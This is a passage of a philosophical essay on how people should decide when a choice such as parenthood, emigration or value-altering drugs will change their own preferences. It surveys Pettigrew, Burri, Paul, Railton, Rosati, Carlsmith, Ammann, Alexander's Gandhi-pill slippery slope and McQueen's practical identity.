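The calculation assumes that a parent's 9 and a childless woman's 8 are on the same scale. Utilities resemble temperatures, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. As Pettigrew explains, we can multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, and they will describe her equally well. We can therefore double all the later parent's ratings, which turns her 9 into an 18. At equal weights, parenthood then scores (2 + 18) ÷ 2 = 10, which beats 8 and reverses the verdict even though nobody's values have changed.

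The zero point matters here too. If we add 6 to all the parent's ratings, her 9 becomes 15 and parenthood scores higher, 8.5 to 8. Fernando's pension choice is easier because he will have the same retired self whichever scheme he chooses, so adding a constant to that self's ratings raises both options' scores equally. He only needs to know how large a difference in one self's ratings corresponds to a given difference in the other's. The woman deciding about parenthood is comparing two later selves who will never both exist, so she also needs to match their zero points.

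Economists have long doubted that we can compare different people's utilities in this way. Briggs argues that the same difficulty arises when one person's preferences change. Pettigrew considers several ways to set a common scale. One of them, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. If parenthood and childlessness were the only outcomes, the woman's present self would give parenthood 0 and childlessness 1. The later parent would give parenthood 1, and the later childless self would give childlessness 1. Parenthood would then score 1 − *w* and childlessness 1, so parenthood could never score higher. Adding more outcomes to the scale would soften this result, but the rule would still treat someone with mild preferences as if she cared as much as a fanatic.

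Another method is to look for outcomes that a person's present and future selves value equally. Suppose she has good reason to think that a migraine will always be as bad for her as it is now, and a good night's sleep always as good. These two fixed points would be enough to put her present and future preferences on a common scale. Such points are hard to find when her life is about to change. A new parent may value sleep much more than she did before, and she can hardly use the scale to check this, because the scale assumes that the value of sleep stays the same.

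If Briggs is right that no common scale exists, the woman can still look at how each self ranks the two lives. Her present self and her later childless self both put childlessness first, while the later parent puts parenthood first. The rankings would settle the question if all three selves agreed, but they don't. Even if they did, the rankings wouldn't show how warmly each self feels about the life she leads, which seemed to be what mattered in Bykvist's example of the village and the city.

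The rule's verdict can also depend on how finely someone describes her options. In Pettigrew's example, a man is considering adopting a girl called Sophie but doesn't know whether she will be an introvert or an extrovert. Pettigrew argues that treating "being Sophie's parent" as one outcome can give a different verdict from treating the two possibilities separately. To avoid this, he says, people should describe each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of their selves will ever care about. This is hard for someone who can't imagine what she will care about as a parent.

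### Who sets the weights?

Even if we solved all these problems and knew every utility exactly, the woman couldn't tell what to do until she had chosen *w*. Burri (2022) argues in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the theory sets no rational limits on the weights except that they sum to 1, so it can approve of nearly any decision after the fact. Someone who has a child can say she gave her present self a weight of 0.1, and someone with identical utilities who stays childless can say she gave hers 0.5. Burri allows that the theory has some use as quality control, because a person has reason to reconsider a decision that no set of weights would support.

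Pettigrew agrees that rationality leaves the weights open but thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, sharing its memories and values. This guards against alienation and stops people from dropping their values whenever another set would be easier to satisfy. It also favours staying the same, because the more a choice would change someone, the less the changed self's satisfaction counts towards making it. The nobleman's young ideals therefore prevail, as does the woman's wish to remain childless.

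Burri tests the suggestion on Fernando. In the published version of Pettigrew's book, Fernando's retired self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets, while his younger self prefers to give it to charity. The younger self is closer, so the suggestion implies that Fernando should bind himself to giving the money away. Burri then reverses the order with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will prefer to give the money away when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. But it seems at least as reasonable for her to defer to her later self, whose values are better.

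Burri suggests that people could give more weight to morally superior preferences, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this. But then they have to decide which preferences are superior, and they can't learn this by predicting what they will want. They would also need a standard of value that doesn't vary between their earlier and later selves. Pettigrew rejected the idea of a single correct utility function because it required too many facts about value that hold for every self, though a standard that covered only moral questions would require far fewer. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more practical guidance than Pettigrew's.

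L. A. Paul's more basic complaint is that the theory makes people treat their future selves as third parties. A woman deciding whether to become a mother wants to know what she should do with her own life, not how to be fair to a stranger who will one day take it over. Pettigrew largely accepts the comparison. He says we have something like a moral duty to our other selves, and likens acting on it to voting against one's narrow interests out of concern for other people. He also thinks we were never the single, unified selves the complaint assumes, citing Hume and some readings of Buddhist doctrine.

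Comparing a future self to another person fits Fernando's case best, because his retired self will exist whatever he decides and will have to live with the decision. It fits parenthood less well, because choosing whether to have a child also helps determine what the future self will prefer. Deferring to those preferences is like a chairman deferring to a committee after appointing new members whose votes he could predict.

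People also don't always think of a changed self as someone else with a claim on them. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending more time with her would gradually change him. He already wants to become more like her, so he has a reason to see her without weighing a future self's interests against his own. Yet by his current values, many of the hours he spent with her would be wasted. Even if only his present preferences count, he still has to decide whether to go by what he values or by what he would like to value.

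## Does endorsement on reflection do better than a forecast?

Giang wants to value joking with his friends more than he does. Predicting that he would come to value it more doesn't settle whether he should let that happen, but he could ask which values he would approve of after learning the relevant facts and thinking hard about them. Approval of one's own preferences under these conditions is called reflective endorsement. Many philosophers trust it more than a prediction of what someone will prefer, because it seems to screen out approval that comes from drugs, false beliefs or mere habit.

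### Competent judges and ideal advisers

John Stuart Mill proposed an early version. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes the idea behind it as the claim that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option is better for her, whatever else is true of it. Former patients have known both illness and health, so they are about as close as real people come to the fully acquainted judges Mill had in mind.

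Later philosophers replaced the judge with an idealised version of the person herself. On a simple view, something is good for you if you would want it once you knew all the facts. That explains why drinking a glass of bleach is bad for a man who thinks it is water. But the view gives the wrong answer about a woman who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts, because she wouldn't want to look it up if she already knew everything. Peter Railton therefore treats the idealised self as an adviser. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, he says a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and reasoned without error. The all-knowing woman would advise her ignorant self to check the film times.

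An adviser can recommend against a change even when the forecast is that the person will be glad of it. Someone who takes Harman's drug will be glad she did, but an adviser who understood the harm, and whose judgement the drug had not warped, would tell her to refuse it. It is less certain that an adviser would help the fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving. If vivid information includes knowing what it is like to love both the child she would have now and Tommy, the adviser may become attached to both. Attachment is one of Harman's defeaters, and more information doesn't remove it.

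David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should consult improved desires instead of actual ones. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the position of the hands *made* it three o'clock, we would have no reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that improving people's desires makes sense only if there are already facts about what is good for them, which the improved desires would reflect more accurately.

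Sobel replies that information has a simpler purpose, to give people an accurate idea of their options. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between tastings and change the order of the flavours, in case the first one mixes with her toothpaste. We don't need any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. This is a good answer for ice cream, but the test works only because trying the flavours doesn't change her tastes.

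### Can one adviser understand every life?

Connie Rosati argues that lives differ from flavours in this way. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Making that choice also means deciding which sensibilities to develop, and normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible, but he grants that one is difficult to imagine.

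Sobel raised related problems in 1994. Suppose people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. The adviser would then have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive her mad. If she had known far better lives than yours, she might see your life as you would see the prospect of living with a severe brain injury, and decide that you would be better off dead. Her outlook would also change over time, so you would have a series of advisers who might contradict one another.

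crazy88 and a co-author consider replacing the adviser with a parliament. They would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member would have to live every life and forget it. However, no member could compare all the lives from experience either, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection might produce a mad majority. Someone would also have to decide how many seats each version got, which is much like setting the weights in Pettigrew's theory.

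They offer the parliament as a way of *finding out* what someone values. Railton's adviser, by contrast, is part of a definition of what is good for a person, and a definition has to give the right answer in every case. Evidence only has to be better than what the person had before. (Their interest is in a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI should start from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.)

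Advice from a perfectly informed version of yourself may still lack authority over you. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how this feels to them, and so may want her to stop. But if she has no such empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what already motivates her. If the woman in Norlin's example wishes she were kinder, the adviser's opinion is relevant by her own standards. If she has no such wish, it is less clear how Beaulieu's reply gives that opinion authority over her.

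Norlin notes that we could set a lower standard and call a person fully informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. Fumagalli, too, defends theories based on informed preferences, not ideal ones. An adviser who meets this lower standard is recognisably the person she advises, so it is easier to see why her opinion should count. Much like the runner who reads a letter from his later self, she has new evidence but not the new desires. But she can't advise anyone about goods that people can appreciate only after they have changed.

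### Choosing a way to reflect

Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some process of idealisation, but he doubts that there is a single correct process. He imagines a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in one place in its design. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and still check that its aim was the same. People's values aren't stored in one place like this. Their desires, habits and principles are mixed together, and the idealiser hopes that reflection will turn them into a settled set of values. Nobody can compare the result with the person's real values, because on this view the result determines them.

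Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will say that it showed her a more compelling way to live. At present she may call it brainwashing. She already knows what she would think afterwards, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether proper reflection includes reading the novel.

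She might require full information, a standard that doesn't seem to depend on anyone's tastes. But the order in which she learned the facts could affect her conclusions, and a mind able to hold them all might care about things that meant nothing to her. More facts also won't necessarily resolve a conflict between, say, loyalty and honesty. She could instead use whatever procedure she favours now, but she may be torn between several, or favour one that shields her from anything that would upset her beliefs. Asking which procedure she would favour after proper reflection is circular, because she would already have to know what counts as proper reflection. A bad procedure can also lead people to approve of it, as when someone is brainwashed into thinking that brainwashing is how people learn the truth.

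A procedure that leads people to approve of it resembles a self-confirming choice. If calm deliberation would make someone approve of calm deliberation, and passionate experience would make her approve of passionate experience, she can't use either approval to decide which to trust. Preferring calm to passion, or consistency to a strong intuition, already expresses a view about what matters.

The idealiser's best reply is that different procedures may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that the altruist considers ten reasonable ways of reflecting. All ten lead her to reject a life devoted to eating bricks, while six lead her to favour emigrating and four to favour staying. She then has a strong reason to avoid the bricks but little guidance about emigrating. The idealiser can tolerate such unclear cases, just as we call some people bald without knowing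 exactly how little hair it takes. The altruist still needs some values to decide which procedures are reasonable, but she doesn't have to pick one and obey it.

Carlsmith accepts that this agreement could be useful. He recommends treating our idealised selves as advisers whom we can choose to follow or ignore, because he thinks people partly create their values by making such choices. He admits that he hasn't worked out how these choices could avoid being arbitrary.

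In practice, someone deciding whether to emigrate can't complete an ideal process of reflection first. She has to predict what she would conclude, and that forecast has to pass the likelihood test too. Her predicted verdict is better evidence than predicted gladness if reflection would expose a bad move. For example, she might realise that she was defending the move only because she couldn't afford to go home. But if she would find good-sounding reasons for whatever she had done, reflecting for longer would make her better at justifying the move without helping her judge it.

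### Judging how the change happens

Perhaps she should examine the process that would change her rather than its result. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values change rather than merely unfold from something already there. A new value may replace an old one, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian, or add to existing ones, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. A person may also refine a value she already has, for example by deciding that honesty rules out misleading people as well as lying to them.

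To explain which changes are legitimate, Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. They acquire the same preference, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann argues that this is because Daniel directs his own change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is less clear. A recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Nobody uses force, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and compulsive viewing may make it harder to stop.

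This account combines several requirements that people often place on a change of values. The person must consent beforehand and reason soundly, nobody may manipulate her, and she must be able to turn back. A critic of Ammann's points out that antidepressants can shift someone's values without giving her reasons, yet most people don't object if she chose to take them. But her consent means less if she didn't know that the drug would give her a serious mental illness.

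Another critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Being unable to turn back, as with parenthood, doesn't show that the change is a mistake. Ammann concedes that insisting on legitimacy would sometimes prevent a good change. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts this loss because she thinks abandoning the requirement would risk much worse.

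Manipulation is hard to define without deciding which values are correct. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince you of anything. This is close to the likelihood test. But it would make people's attachment to the town they were raised in suspect, which seems harmless, because they would have grown attached to any other town too. It would not make the egoist novel suspect, because the novel works only because of its content.

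Consent also has to be given by a particular person at a particular time. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises this problem for theories on which people are autonomous, or self-governing, if they would endorse their preferences on reflection. If endorsing a preference while you have it is enough, an addict may count as autonomous. But many devoted parents won't count if you must have endorsed it beforehand, because they didn't endorse a parent's preferences before they had children. Asking which preferences they would prefer to have doesn't help, since those higher-order preferences often change at the same time.

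A test devised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein illustrates the difficulty. Under this test, nudging people, for instance by putting one option at the top of a list, is acceptable if they would be happy with the influence and the decision "as judged by themselves". Drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child when he is firmly opposed to it. He comes to love the child, and when officials reveal what they did, he is glad they did it. The policy passes the test for the same reason that the fourteen-year-old girl can truthfully predict she will be glad.

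Requiring the man to agree beforehand would stop the government, but it might also rule out a mild nudge towards organ donation for someone who is slightly opposed to it now and would later be pleased. Pettigrew leaves open whether there is a better test. One possible test is whether people would accept the *method* in advance, whatever it was used for. Few would agree to blackmail, but most would probably accept a nudge that relies on the order of a list, since they know something has to come first.

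### Selling pacifism one per cent at a time

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts him with someone with hay fever who would happily take a drug to stop caring about pollen. It suggests that we can tell which of our concerns are morally significant by asking which we would refuse to give up. The comparison is loose, because the hay-fever drug mainly changes how pollen affects the person and leaves her values unchanged.

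In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) makes the case harder by dividing it into small steps. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. Suppose he is willing to go down to 95 per cent of his original reluctance but no further. After five pills, however, he cares slightly less about pacifism and is now willing to go down to 90 per cent, so he takes the sixth. If every version of him will accept a drop of five points, after 20 rounds he has taken 100 pills, earned $100 million and lost all his reluctance to kill.

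Each Gandhi consents to the pills he takes. He needn't have any false beliefs about them, and the person offering them needn't hide anything. An antidote would make little difference, because a Gandhi who had reached 50 per cent would not want to return to 100. Being able to reverse a change is a safeguard only while the person still has some reason to reverse it. Each step passes the tests that Elsa's cult fails, yet the first Gandhi would be horrified by the result.

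He can avoid it by looking further ahead. If he foresees that each version of him will accept the next five pills, he should treat the first as the start of the whole series, which gives him reason to refuse it unless he can commit himself to stopping. Alexander suggests that he swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, a fairly arbitrary line that works because the person treats it as special. The fence constrains a later Gandhi who wants to go on. Pettigrew describes the same conflict in a man who installs an app that logs him off social media after five minutes. The man has reduced his later self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each successive self, but he may just be governing himself if it belongs to the whole person.

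The case suggests a stricter rule, that the self at the start must approve of the total change and not just of the next step. But reverse the example and imagine a violent man who accepts a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1 per cent *more* reluctant to kill. He too would be appalled by where he ends up, and the stricter rule would protect his violence just as it protects Gandhi's pacifism. Most of us would want him to keep taking the pills. That judgement depends on which values are better, and a test that looks only at the process can't supply it. (Ammann, Carlsmith and Alexander also write about AI, where there is a related question about what a system should do when the values it is meant to serve can change.)

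### Reasons a person has before the change

Gandhi takes the pills for the money and sees nothing good in being more willing to kill. Daniel, by contrast, listens to jazz because he suspects there is something good in it. Agnes Callard calls someone like Daniel an aspirant. According to Ammann, Callard holds that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Someone might take up haute cuisine or try to become courageous in this way, before she can fully say what is valuable about it.

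An aspirant already has a reason to begin, though she understands it poorly, so she doesn't have to argue that she will be glad afterwards. She can check whether her understanding improves as she goes on. After a month of concerts, Daniel may hear how the players answer one another, or he may decide that he was only trying to impress his friend. Giang can think about spending time with Gail in the same way, since he already suspects that her frivolity has something worthwhile in it.

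The suspicion can be wrong. A recruit may join Elsa's cult sincerely sensing that its members have found something precious, and the cult will then strengthen her conviction. Aspiration is more trustworthy when the learner could discover that the suspicion was wrong. Some changes may also be shallower than they look. Ammann considers the objection that a man who learns to love poetry has only found a new way to get the pleasure he always wanted. If so, his preferences have not changed fundamentally.

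Someone may face a life-changing choice without any glimpse of the new values it might bring. In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen proposes that she consult her practical identity, which is the set of values, commitments and social roles she endorses now. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. In the same way, a man who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend does so because he wants to be a good friend, without first comparing how the two evenings would feel.

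McQueen's approach also produces reasons that a person can give to the people her choice affects. A husband will not want to hear that his wife married him to find out what marriage was like. She can instead say "because I love you," which describes something she cared about before the wedding. McQueen therefore thinks that Paul gives too much weight to discovery, especially in decisions about marriage and children.

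One objection is that the experience may change Julia's identity, so that she comes home no longer caring about medicine. McQueen asks why this should matter to her now, if she can neither predict nor control it and wants her actions to express what she values. That is persuasive when the change is unpredictable. When she can foresee it, McQueen's advice seems closer to letting her present preferences alone decide, which has the drawback shown by the reckless young climber. A person's present identity can also be a bad guide if something like Elsa's cult produced it, though McQueen appeals only to the parts that the person endorses on reflection.

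People's commitments sometimes conflict. A woman might value family life and caring for others, but also travelling and being alone. If her commitments give her good reasons both to have children and not to, McQueen says she may break the tie by asking whether she is curious to find out what parenthood is like, or whether she is resilient enough to make the best of whatever happens.
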